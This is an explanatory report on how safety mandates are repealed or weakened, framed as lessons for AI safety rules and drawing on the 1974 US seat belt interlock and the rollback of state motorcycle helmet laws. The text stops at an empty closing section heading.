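# Lessons from repealed safety mandates for the durability of AI safety rules

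## What a safety mandate is and how one is undone

A safety mandate is a legal duty to do, fit or use something to prevent harm. Examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and regulations that make carmakers install seat belts. Some mandates last so long that people stop thinking of them as rules, while others disappear within months or decades, even when they save lives. This difference now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments revoked, postponed or replaced several early AI safety rules between 2023 and 2026.

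A rule's durability is how long its core duty stays in force and is enforced, through opposition and changes of government. The definition includes enforcement because officials can stop applying a rule without repealing it.

### Rules for users and rules for makers

Some mandates require people to behave in a certain way, such as wearing a helmet, fastening a seat belt or obeying a speed limit. Others regulate what manufacturers build. Police have to enforce a behaviour rule against millions of people on every trip, whereas a product rule binds a small number of companies, and most buyers never deal with it directly.

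For much of the twentieth century, American road safety policy focused on the driver. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of airbag regulation, reports that professionals in the field wanted better roads, stricter policing and more careful driving, and believed that drivers caused almost every accident. (Albaum was an insurance executive and a former board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading proponent of airbags, which supported the book.) A minority wanted to change the car instead. One of them, Arthur Stevens, argued in 1941 that teaching top car executives to fix their designs would be easier than teaching safe driving to the masses. In 1965 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader made the general argument that measures work better when they do not depend on people's continued cooperation.

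Product rules and behaviour rules can overlap, though. British carmakers had to fit front seat belts from 1965. Weston notes in *Paternalism in Historical Context* (2023) that only about 30 per cent of drivers wore them by the early 1970s, and the government began to consider making their use compulsory. A rule for manufacturers can also change what drivers do. For instance, it can require an ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until someone has met a condition such as fastening a belt.

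### Who makes the rules in the United States

Congress often writes only the outline of a federal statute and delegates the detail to a federal agency, which issues regulations with the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect (Congressional Research Service, *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*, 2025). Presidents can issue executive orders, which are written instructions to the government. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, according to Richards, *Executive Orders* (2021). States make their own laws on many everyday matters, and until the 1960s state and local governments were responsible for the rules and safety of the roads.

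President Lyndon Johnson changed that on September 9, 1966, by signing two laws. One, the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, required the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards for new vehicles, a task that soon passed to the new Department of Transportation. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety, and set a minimum level of performance in objective terms. Once a standard took effect, nobody could make, import or sell a new vehicle that fell short of it. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series. The standards placed no duty on car buyers.

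The companion Highway Safety Act, *Public Law 89-564* (1966), required each state to run a highway safety programme approved by the Secretary, covering areas such as driver education, licensing and traffic control. From January 1, 1969, a state without an approved programme stood to lose 10 per cent of its federal-aid highway funds, which would be shared among the other states. This is a funding condition, meaning a requirement that states adopt a rule or lose some federal money.

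The two designs leave a rule vulnerable to repeal at different levels of government. A vehicle standard binds companies nationwide and requires no decision from state legislatures. Under a funding condition, state law imposes the duty on motorists. If Congress drops the penalty, the state laws remain in force, but each legislature can then repeal its own without losing highway money.

### The ways a rule is undone

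| Way | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A law ceases to exist | Congress for federal statutes; state legislatures, and in some states voters, for state laws |
| Rescission | An agency withdraws its own regulation | The agency that issued it |
| Revocation | An executive order ends | The president who issued it or any later one |
| Preemption | Federal law overrides state law | Congress, or an agency using power from Congress |
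| Postponement | A start date or deadline moves back | The agency for a regulation; the legislature for a statute |
| Narrowing | The duty covers less or binds less tightly | Whoever has power to amend the rule |
| Loss of funding | No money remains to carry out the rule | Congress or a state legislature |
| Non-enforcement | The rule stays on the books, unapplied | Agencies, prosecutors and police |

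Courts can strike a rule down as well, but only on legal grounds, such as a breach of procedure or a missing explanation.

Executive orders are the easiest to undo. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. All three acted within weeks of taking office. Congress can also nullify an order that a president issued under delegated power.

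Rescinding a regulation takes longer. The agency normally has to repeat the notice-and-comment process it used to make the rule, and courts expect a reasoned explanation for the change. For vehicle standards, Congress also required that a revocation take effect no sooner than 180 days after the order, unless the Secretary published good reasons for a different date.

Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", which courts have treated as essentially an emergency exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the administration has stretched this exception. In April 2025 the Department of Energy withdrew a rule on water flow from shower heads about a week after the president told it to, with no comment period and no explanation beyond the president's order, and nobody sued. Judges have been less accommodating when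 opponents have sued. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a pause on wind energy approvals that the agencies had justified by citing the president's directive.

Postponing a rule can achieve much of what rescinding it would, and sooner. Courts normally treat suspending a rule as amending or repealing it, so that agencies cannot use delay to avoid the full procedure. But litigation is slow. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency extended deadlines for oil and gas companies to control methane emissions, without taking comments first. Environmental groups challenged the extension, but the companies kept their extra time while the case was pending. In December the agency issued a final version of the extension, and the court dismissed the first challenge as moot without deciding whether the agency had acted lawfully.

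Federal statutes are the hardest to remove, because repeal needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Even a repeal may leave the substance of a law in place. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 1381*, Congress repealed the text of the 1966 vehicle safety law in 1994, but it had moved the provisions into the transportation part of the US Code.

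Congress can also cancel an agency's regulation through a fast-track procedure in the Congressional Review Act of 1996, again with the president's signature or a veto override. The agency may not then reissue the rule "in substantially the same form" unless a later law authorises it, so a new administration cannot just bring the rule back, as it could after a rescission. Time limits mostly confine the procedure to recent rules, though a new Congress can also cancel rules from the last months of the previous one. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) reports that Congress used the procedure once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) counts 22 resolutions enacted in 2025 by mid-December, more than half of the 42 ever enacted.

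Preemption is different because it can replace a state's rule with a stronger one, a weaker one or none. In the 1966 vehicle law, Congress barred states from keeping any standard "not identical" to a federal standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A state could not require safer cars than the federal government did, except for vehicles it bought for its own use. The bar applied only while a federal standard was in effect, so if a federal agency revoked a standard, states could again set their own.

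The remaining methods attract less notice. Lawmakers can narrow a duty by changing a word. State highway programmes had to follow federal "standards" under the 1966 law, but only federal "guidelines" in the version of the same section that appears in the U.S. Code's *Highway safety programs* (2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* points out that Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on developing, finalising or implementing a rule, which leaves the rule's text in place but provides no money to apply it. The Highway Safety Act itself allowed a form of non-enforcement. The Secretary could suspend the 10 per cent penalty against a state for as long as seemed necessary, after finding that the suspension was in the public interest.

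### The argument about paternalism

A paternalistic rule limits people's choices mainly for their own protection. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against such rules in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may reason or plead with him for his own good, but they may not punish him. Mill made an exception for children. Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, trace this position to worries that states will abuse a power to protect people from themselves and that outsiders will misjudge what is good for someone else.

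A common reply is that the choice was not fully informed or free. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains that soft paternalism is the view that only this sort of interference is justified. Supporters of a British seat belt law argued along these lines in the 1970s, telling Parliament that people misjudged the risk, forgot their belts, or left them off so as not to offend the driver. The reply is sound for such cases, but it does not cover a motorcyclist who knows the risk and still prefers to ride without a helmet. Weston found that few members of Parliament pursued the argument very far.

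Supporters relied far more on the other reply, that injuries also burden people besides the victim. Ambulance crews and nurses had to treat the injured, families had to care for them for years afterwards, and taxpayers funded the hospitals. Members gave only loose estimates of the total cost: one peer put it at £115 million a year in 1973, and another at about £40 million in 1974. Opponents answered that every choice affects others somehow. The Conservative MP Enoch Powell said that on this reasoning Parliament could create offences in every aspect of life, and others asked whether mountaineering and over-eating would be next. Nicholas Ridley, also a Conservative, called the appeal to hospital costs "repulsive", because sharing such costs was the whole purpose of the National Health Service.

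Powell's objection seems right insofar as a burden on others cannot settle the question alone, since somebody still has to weigh it against what the rule takes away. Many supporters of the seat belt law did this openly. They granted that the law was paternalistic but said the loss of freedom was tiny compared with the lives saved. By Weston's account, this argument became widely accepted.

The objection to paternalism also partly applies to product rules. A ban on selling cars without seat belts restricts manufacturers to protect buyers, some of whom would have accepted the risk for a lower price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism, because the law restricts people other than those it protects. The buyer's loss is harder to see, which may be one reason such rules provoke less anger.

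The objection's political force also depends on whose freedom is at stake. When Parliament took the power to require motorcycle helmets in 1962, only two MPs objected. Few MPs rode motorcycles, and they could portray riders as reckless youngsters who needed looking after. A seat belt law would have covered a large part of the electorate, at a time when talk of individual freedom was much more common. Passing one took at least ten attempts between 1973 and 1981.

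### Durability and merit

A rule's durability is separate from its merit. Legislators sometimes repeal a rule because it was badly designed, and a mistaken rule can last for decades because nobody has enough reason to attack it. In 1966 Congress plainly expected some vehicle standards to be revoked, since the section that ordered the Secretary to issue them also gave the Secretary the power to revoke them. Ending a rule also doesn't always change what people do. When the Department of Energy withdrew a shower head standard in 2025, almost every shower head on the market already met it, which Hart-Curran and Kranz suggest is why nobody challenged the withdrawal in court.

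Three repeals in American road safety are well documented. Federal regulators required seat belt interlocks in 1974 model cars, but the requirement lasted little more than a year before Congress prohibited it. Most states passed motorcycle helmet laws under pressure from a 1966 condition on federal funding, and many repealed or weakened them after Congress lifted the penalty in 1976. The national speed limit of 55 miles per hour began in 1974 as a way to save fuel, and Congress abolished it in 1995.

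## The 1974 seat belt interlock and the burden on drivers

The interlock had the shortest life of the three. Congress banned it 14 months after it took effect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle standards for the Department of Transportation, had required the interlock but regarded it as a stopgap. The agency wanted passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect occupants in a crash without requiring them to do anything.

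### Why regulators turned to an interlock

By the early 1970s new American cars had seat belts, but few people wore them. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed more than 4,000 drivers of recent models, 16 per cent were wearing lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 per cent in small cities. In a 1972 advertising experiment that Albaum describes, half of 13,000 cable television subscribers in one city saw frequent prime-time messages about belts and the other half saw none. The Institute found no significant difference in belt use between the two groups.

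A gentler device, required from January 1972, did no better. Carmakers that did not fit passive restraints had to install a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. The Institute observed 5,600 cars from that model year and found that drivers with the buzzer wore belts 18 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for drivers without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

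NHTSA had planned to require passive restraints from 1973, and the carmakers took their objections to the White House. On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford met President Richard Nixon in the Oval Office, where Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to stop the airbag regulations. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, protested and insisted on hearing the order from Nixon himself, who confirmed it.

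That September another aide, Peter Flanigan, brought Nixon a compromise that Volpe proposed after negotiations with the industry. Passive restraints would not be required until the 1976 models. Until then, carmakers could instead install an ignition interlock and three-point belts, which combine a lap belt and a shoulder belt. Flanigan told Nixon that the companies would say publicly that they had wanted a later date, but that they had privately assured him the rule was "entirely acceptable."

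Representative John Moss and Ralph Nader later said that the White House had imposed the interlock. Albaum found no direct evidence for this in the memos or the meeting transcript. Peugeot, Renault and two seat belt organisations had suggested an interlock to NHTSA in 1970, and Ford promoted it repeatedly in 1971. Albaum thinks it most likely came out of the negotiations that Nixon's order set off, as a way to delay passive restraints. Nobody had shown that drivers would put up with the interlock, and if Albaum is right, NHTSA chose it partly because it suited a political bargain.

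Carmakers could still choose passive restraints instead of the interlock, but almost all of them chose the interlock. In December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld NHTSA's power to require passive restraints but rejected the crash-test dummy that the standard relied on, which delayed airbags again. As a result, the interlock, a stopgap, was the only part of the plan that most motorists encountered.

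### How the device worked

Drivers had found two easy ways to silence the 1972 buzzer. They left the belt permanently buckled and tucked it behind the seat, or they tied a knot in it so that it could not retract. The engineers designed the interlock to defeat both tricks by checking the order of events:

1. A sensor in the seat detected that someone had sat down.
2. After that, and not before, the person had to buckle the belt or pull it more than four inches out of its reel.
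3. The starter motor would turn only when this had happened at every occupied front seat next to a door.
4. If someone unfastened a belt during the trip, a buzzer sounded.

Drivers had to repeat the sequence every time they started the car, even to move it a few yards up the driveway. The seat sensor could not distinguish a passenger from a heavy bag of groceries, so a bag on a seat with the belt unfastened could keep the car from starting. A failed sensor or connection could also strand a driver who had followed the sequence correctly.

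### The carmakers' warnings and the only pilot study

General Motors and Chrysler raised doubts about reliability as soon as NHTSA proposed the interlock in 1971, though both were pleased that passive restraints would be delayed. Volvo said there was no evidence that an interlock would get more people to wear belts than a warning system that checked the same order of events. By April 1973 General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had petitioned NHTSA to drop the requirement because they expected breakdowns to anger customers. A national advisory committee on vehicle safety also opposed it. NHTSA answered that the carmakers' concerns were speculative and that quality control was their responsibility.

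Regulators have reason to discount warnings from companies that don't want to be regulated, but NHTSA had very little evidence of its own. Congress asked the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, to review the episode. For *Buckling Up* (2004), the board's committee could find only one NHTSA-funded study that had compared interlocks with reminders before the rule took effect.

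Cohen and Brown ran that study in 1973 on fleets of rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 per cent of trips in cars with a reminder and an interlock, on 51 and 49 per cent in cars with one of two kinds of reminder but no interlock, and on 23 per cent in cars with neither. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the result supported keeping the buzzer, which did nearly as well and could not leave a driver stranded.

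Rental cars were a poor place to test either device, however, because people rarely tamper with a car they will return in a few days. That probably explains why the buzzer seemed to double belt use in rental cars but did almost nothing in privately owned ones. Cohen and Brown did find the resistance that mattered later, as a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car, and drivers with the more demanding systems liked them less.

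The car industry knew about a year and a half ahead that the interlock was coming, since a White House science office report of February 1972 already listed it as a requirement for 1973. That is hard to reconcile with critics' complaints of haste, such as a retrospective column in The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news outlet, which said NHTSA gave carmakers only six months to prepare. The details did change very late. In June 1973, about two months before the rule took effect, NHTSA dropped the interlock for the front middle seat and removed the injury limits that the belts were supposed to meet. NHTSA could have used the year and a half to test the interlock in cars that people owned, but it did not.

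### What the interlock did to belt use

Belt use in the 1974 models was far higher than anything advertising or buzzers had achieved. In 1975 Leon Robertson, who had worked on the Institute's earlier studies, published observations from 138 sites in and around six cities. In 1974 cars with the interlock, 59 per cent of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars with the buzzer. Most belted drivers in the 1974 cars wore both the lap and the shoulder belt, while most in the 1973 cars wore only the lap belt.

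NHTSA commissioned a larger survey from the Opinion Research Corporation. Observers at junctions in 19 cities noted which front-seat occupants were belted and took down licence numbers to confirm each car's model year from state records. At first the interlock more than doubled belt use, from about 28 per cent in 1973 cars to about 67 per cent in 1974 cars. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) also reports use by month. The share of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wearing both belts fell from 64 per cent in February 1974 to 41 per cent in November. The follow-up, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976), put it at 35 per cent in June 1975. In 1973 cars, the share wearing both belts stayed close to 3 per cent throughout.

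Part of the gain may have come from the belt itself. The 1974 models had a one-piece belt with a reel that let the wearer lean forward. Earlier shoulder belts were separate and awkward, and hardly anyone used them. The surveys cannot fully separate the effect of the new belt from that of the interlock. Still, the interlock clearly got some people to wear belts when nothing else had. Among 1,284 drivers who said they did not use the belt in an older car, 52 per cent said they used it in their 1974 model.

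The decline happened because owners learned how to defeat the system. By the time of the telephone interviews, 33 per cent of 2,226 drivers said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Men had mostly done it themselves, while women mostly said that a relative or someone else had. Another 13 per cent left the device working but got round it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or hooking it over a door handle. A further 23 per cent wanted to disable it but had not, and nearly all of these said they had never got around to it. The share of drivers whose interlock had been disabled matches the third of rental drivers who said in 1973 that they would disable it.

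Fewer drivers, about 19 per cent, reported a malfunction in the mechanism. The most common problem, reported by 9 per cent, was that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. Drivers who had had the car longer were more likely to report a malfunction, from 17 per cent at up to six months to 26 per cent at 15 to 18 months. About half of those who reported a malfunction were still driving with it.

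The number of lives the interlock saved is harder to establish. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA at the time, later said he felt it had saved some. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Highway Safety Research Institute studied 1973 and 1974 cars that had been damaged badly enough to need towing. Occupants of the 1974 cars were ten times as likely to be wearing the full set of belts, and those belts reduced severe injuries more than the 1973 lap belts did. Yet the researchers found little overall reduction in severe injuries between the two model years, which they called a paradox. Because more people wore belts that protected them, the interlock probably saved lives, but this study doesn't show how many.

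### How Congress repealed it

Complaints began with the first 1974 models. By October 19, 1973, about two months after the rule took effect, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that over 98 per cent of the writers opposed it. They called it cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement of individual rights. Dealers said it put buyers off. Newspapers reported on interlocks that malfunctioned, and many mechanics helped owners disconnect theirs.

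Drivers then wrote to Congress. In August 1974 the House was debating a bill on vehicle defects and school bus safety when Louis Wyman, a Republican from New Hampshire, offered an amendment to forbid the interlock and any belt warning other than a light. It would also have guaranteed carmakers the option of fitting belts instead of passive restraints. Members told stories of stranded motorists and argued for freedom of choice. The amendment passed 339 to 49. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed the result to the "volume and vehemence" of mail from constituents.

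Hardly anyone defended the interlock. Moss, who led the opposition to Wyman, made little effort to save it and told the House that it was the product of White House intervention. He concentrated on protecting the passive restraint standard, as did the insurers and safety groups who lobbied the Senate after the House vote. These groups had always wanted airbags and regarded the interlock as a detour. The carmakers called for its end, including Iacocca, whose company had promoted it harder than any other American manufacturer and who later claimed to have helped develop it. The drivers who would survive a crash because of the interlock did not know in advance that it would save them.

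On September 11 the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a motion by James Buckley and Thomas Eagleton to outlaw interlocks and require congressional approval for any restraint other than belts. Buckley and Eagleton then withdrew it because they had attached it to a highway bill rather than to the Senate counterpart of the House bill. Buckley said the vote had still put the Senate on record and amounted to an instruction to its negotiators to accept the House position. The two chambers agreed on a common text in October.

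On October 27, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the bill that ended the interlock requirement. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he acknowledged that the interlock had a "laudable goal" but called it "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual." He also urged Americans to buckle up and asked them not to drive faster than 55 miles per hour, another federal restriction, which he credited with saving lives.

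### What the 1974 law banned

The *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* cancelled the existing requirement and gave NHTSA 60 days to rewrite its standard. After that, no federal vehicle standard could require an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or accept either device as a way of complying. The law defined a continuous buzzer as any that sounded outside the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Carmakers could still install interlocks voluntarily.

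Another clause made it easy to remove interlocks from cars already on the road. The law barred dealers and repair shops from disabling federally required safety equipment but made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers.

The backlash also led Congress to restrict future restraint rules. NHTSA could still let carmakers choose between belts and an alternative. But before it could require anything other than belts, it had to hold a hearing with oral testimony and send the standard to both houses of Congress. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval within 60 days of continuous session, the standard would not take effect. The president could not veto the resolution. Once one standard had got through this procedure, later ones did not have to repeat it.

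Ford's advisers doubted that this was constitutional. According to the budget office memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), the Justice Department had consistently objected to such vetoes. The Department of Transportation was inclined not to contest the section. Its lawyers noted that the negotiators had considered letting a single house block a standard, and the department called the section "the most favorable compromise that was attainable." The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, did not favour the section but accepted the bill because of its other provisions. Later that year Congress also ended the extra federal grants it had offered to states that passed seat belt laws.

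NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light that came on for four to eight seconds whenever the driver turned the key, and a buzzer that sounded for the same length of time if the driver was unbelted. This was about as much as the law allowed. Westefeld and Phillips tested the system in a separate 1976 study of 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport. Drivers wore both belts in 13.1 per cent of the cars with the new reminder and 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder. They concluded that the new reminder did not work. They got the best results from a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a check that the driver had sat down first.

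Belt use had usually been higher in newer models than in older ones, but it then fell with each model year from 1975 to 1977, according to NHTSA figures reported in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. Across cars of all ages, belt use fell from 25 to about 20 per cent in three years.

### Did drivers reject compulsion or a bad device?

One explanation for the repeal is that Americans refused to let a machine force them to wear a belt. The other is that they rejected a faulty product that the government had introduced without proper trials. The difference matters for anyone designing a similar rule, because better engineering would solve only the second problem.

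The Transportation Research Board committee leaned towards the second view. It found the reaction "hardly surprising", given that belts were clumsy, the sensors were unreliable and no state yet required belt use. The survey partly supports this. Only 31 per cent of drivers called the shoulder belt comfortable. About 12 per cent of all drivers said they had bypassed the interlock because of physical discomfort, while 5 per cent cited opposition on principle. Nor did compulsion always provoke revolt. In the Australian state of Victoria, which had made belt use compulsory in 1970, 75 per cent of people in metropolitan areas complied.

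Westefeld and Phillips found that 72 per cent of drivers with no complaints about comfort said they wore both belts, against 7 per cent of those with the most complaints. These figures overstate the link between comfort and belt use, because the study counted bypassing the interlock due to discomfort as a complaint, which built some of the correlation into the measure.

Malfunctions cannot explain most of the hostility, though. In the same survey, 59 per cent of drivers had an unfavourable impression of the interlock, but only 19 per cent had experienced a fault. Even if everyone who experienced a fault disliked the device, about two thirds of those who disliked it had not experienced one. Westefeld and Phillips wrote in 1976 that many people resented the interlock because they felt forced.

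The terms of the repeal also suggest that Congress was worried about more than reliability. It could have ordered better sensors or a delay, but it banned interlocks however well they worked. It also banned the continuous buzzer, which had never stranded anyone. Four years later, a national survey found that Americans preferred automatic crash protection, by two to one, to policies that would force them to wear belts through technology or fines.

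The two explanations are probably connected. Most people had been avoiding an uncomfortable belt by not wearing it. The interlock took away that option, so several times a day they felt the belt's faults as something the government was doing to them. A comfortable belt and a reliable sensor would have reduced the number of angry drivers, perhaps enough to save the rule, but would not have won over the drivers who told Cohen and Brown that they would disconnect even a buzzer. NHTSA might have learned how large each group was from a trial in privately owned cars.

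### How long the ban lasted

The ban on buzzers stayed in force after the circumstances that produced it had changed. By 2004 every state except New Hampshire required adults to wear belts, and about 75 per cent of people did, but NHTSA still could not require a reminder longer than eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board committee found no scientific basis for that limit. According to General Motors survey data, 70 per cent of motorists buckled up after starting the car, and many told interviewers that by then they had forgotten the chime or never heard it over the radio.

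Carmakers remained free to do more, but memories of 1974 made them cautious, and none was developing an interlock. Ford was the first to add a stronger reminder, a chime and flashing light that repeated at intervals for up to five minutes. In interviews that NHTSA conducted for the committee, nearly two thirds of people who wore belts only some of the time rated such reminders acceptable. The committee concluded that a device has to be intrusive enough to make people act but still tolerable to them.

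Congress loosened the ban in 2012, 38 years after passing it, through the Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act. The act removed the eight-second limit on buzzers and allowed a standard to accept an interlock as one way of complying, though NHTSA still may not require one. It also told the agency to write a rule on reminders for rear seats. NHTSA did not make use of the change on buzzers until January 2025, when it issued that rule and included stronger warnings for the front seats. The rule as issued gave carmakers until September 2026 to comply for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear.

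### The mandate to detect impaired drivers

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that can detect a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and then "prevent or limit" the car's operation. Like the interlock, this technology could keep people from driving their own cars. It may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. It has to work passively, so the driver will not have to blow into a tube.

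The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule but allowed the Secretary of Transportation to extend it. In January 2024, NHTSA asked for public comment on the possible technologies, a step that comes before proposing a rule, and the deadline passed without a rule.

Opponents call the device a "kill switch" and fear that the government or someone else could use it to track drivers or shut down their cars. The law does not call for remote control or police access to the system, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests that an official would decide whether a car runs. But the law does call for a device that can overrule the driver, and it leaves open what happens to the data and how a sober driver could contest a mistake.

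The 1974 interlock burdened every driver at every start, whereas a perfect impairment detector would burden only drunk drivers, and few people defend a right to drive drunk. But errors would extend the burden to sober drivers. If the detector wrongly stopped one trip in a thousand, someone who drove twice a day would be stopped about once every 16 months, possibly at night or in an emergency. At that rate, most households would soon have a story like the ones members of Congress told in 1974.

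Attempts to block the mandate have so far failed in the House. In November 2023 Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, proposed to deny NHTSA the money to carry it out, and lost by 229 votes to 201. A similar amendment failed in January 2026 by a wider margin, 268 to 164. Other Republicans have sought to repeal the provision in bills such as the No Kill Switches in Cars Act. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which speaks for families who can name the people they lost, campaigned for the mandate, and the interlock lacked such a defender. Both votes also took place before any car built to comply with the mandate had stopped someone from driving, so it had not yet faced the reaction from drivers that led to the interlock's repeal.

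## Motorcycle helmet laws and their organised opponents

The repeal of motorcycle helmet laws is harder to explain than the end of the interlock, because most American motorcyclists obeyed them. In Colorado, observers found 99.7 per cent of riders wearing helmets while the state required it. Helmets also could not stop a vehicle from starting, as the interlock could, and in several states most riders told pollsters they favoured the law. More than half of the states still repealed or narrowed their laws within a few years.

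### The federal penalty and its removal

In 1967 the federal government issued a standard under the Highway Safety Act that required states to make every motorcyclist and passenger wear a helmet. Besides the act's 10 per cent highway penalty, a state that refused risked all of its federal highway safety money, as Livingston explains in *A Case for Helmet Use*. (Charles Livingston was in charge of traffic safety programmes at NHTSA.)

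Georgia passed a helmet law in 1966, and 11 states had one by the time the standard appeared. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, who later evaluated two repeals for NHTSA, count 22 states with laws covering all riders by the end of 1967 and 14 more in 1968. By 1975, 47 states had such laws.

The exceptions were California, Illinois and Utah. California had never passed a helmet law. Illinois had passed one, but its supreme court struck it down in 1969, ruling that a rider's own safety was a personal matter. Utah required helmets only above 35 miles per hour. In July 1975 the Secretary of Transportation announced plans to penalise all three.

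Congress stepped in before any of the three states lost money. In May 1976 it barred the department from requiring states to make adult riders wear helmets. It also abolished the 10 per cent penalty for breaches of every other highway safety standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* (2008), part of the reason given was that the three states were about to be penalised. The threat had worked on 47 states, but Congress withdrew it at the first serious attempt to carry it out. It probably mattered that one of the three was California, which had more members in the House than any other state.

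Members of Congress assumed the states would keep their helmet laws because the evidence for helmets was strong and the courts had upheld the laws, according to *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation* (Lynn, 1978), a review written for Virginia's highway safety officials.

### Counting the repeals

Sources give different totals for the repeals that followed, partly because their counts end at different dates and partly because many use "repeal" for two kinds of change. Some states dropped the helmet requirement for everyone, while others kept it only for young riders, usually those under 18.

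In January 1978 Lynn counted nine states that had repealed their laws and 14 that had narrowed them. Her nine include Illinois, where a court had ended the law. Rhode Island and Arizona had changed their laws in May 1975, a year before Congress lifted the penalty. Governors in four states vetoed changes, and only Maine's legislature overrode the veto. The vetoes in Texas and South Carolina delayed change only briefly, and both states had narrowed their laws by September 1979.

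Livingston counts 27 states that had repealed or narrowed their helmet laws by 1979. The Congressional Research Service repeats this figure as the number of states that "repealed" their laws, but most of the 27 had only narrowed them. By September 1979, 19 states required helmets for all riders, 21 required them only for young riders, and 10 had no requirement. The 1976 amendment may have encouraged narrowing over full repeal, because it exempted only riders aged 18 or older from the federal standard.

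### The second cycle

In 1989 Senator John Chafee, a Republican from Rhode Island, proposed withholding up to 10 per cent of highway aid from states that did not require both motorcycle helmets and seat belts. *Paternalism and its discontents* (2007), Jones and Bayer's history of the helmet debate, describes the Senate hearing that October. Daniel Patrick Moynihan compared helmets with compulsory vaccination. James Jeffords replied that vaccination protects other people, and asked whether the government would regulate diets next or make motorcyclists wear armoured suits.

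Moynihan then asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to review the research. Its 1991 report drew on 46 studies and found that helmet use rose and deaths fell after states adopted laws covering all riders. That December Congress passed a weaker version of Chafee's plan, which offered grants to states with helmet laws. From the 1994 fiscal year, it also moved a share of the other states' highway construction money into those states' safety programmes. Jones and Bayer put that share at 3 per cent. California, which had held out since 1967, began requiring helmets for all riders on January 1, 1992.

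This penalty lasted four years. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, and in 1995 Congress repealed the helmet provision after lobbying by motorcyclists. It also abolished the national speed limit that year. Arkansas and Texas narrowed their helmet laws in 1997, Kentucky in 1998, Louisiana in 1999, Florida in 2000, Pennsylvania in 2003, Michigan in 2012, and Missouri and Nebraska in the 2020s. Louisiana restored its law in 2004. All of these states kept a helmet rule for younger riders, so this second wave only narrowed the laws, although supporters and opponents usually call the changes repeals.

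Some states attached conditions when they relaxed their helmet laws. Florida let riders aged 21 or over go without a helmet if they had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. Pennsylvania let riders of the same age do so if they had held a motorcycle licence for two years or completed a safety course.

*All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire as the only three states with no helmet law. The institute supports all-rider laws.

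| Date | States covering all riders | States covering some riders | States with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 47 | 1 | 2 |
| September 1979 | 19 | 21 | 10 |
| January 2008 | 20 | 27 | 3 |
| July 2025 | 17 | 30 | 3 |

Washington, D.C., also requires all riders to wear helmets, but Congress can override the city's rules. In 2026, members of both houses introduced bills to repeal the requirement. *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws First Step Toward Rolling Back* (Woodard, 2026) reports that one co-sponsor called this a first step towards undoing helmet laws nationwide. Safety groups wrote to congressional leaders in November to oppose the bills. *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle Helmet Requirement in DC* (Austin, 2026) counts 68 motorcyclists killed in the city in ten years, including seven in 2026.

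### How a minority won

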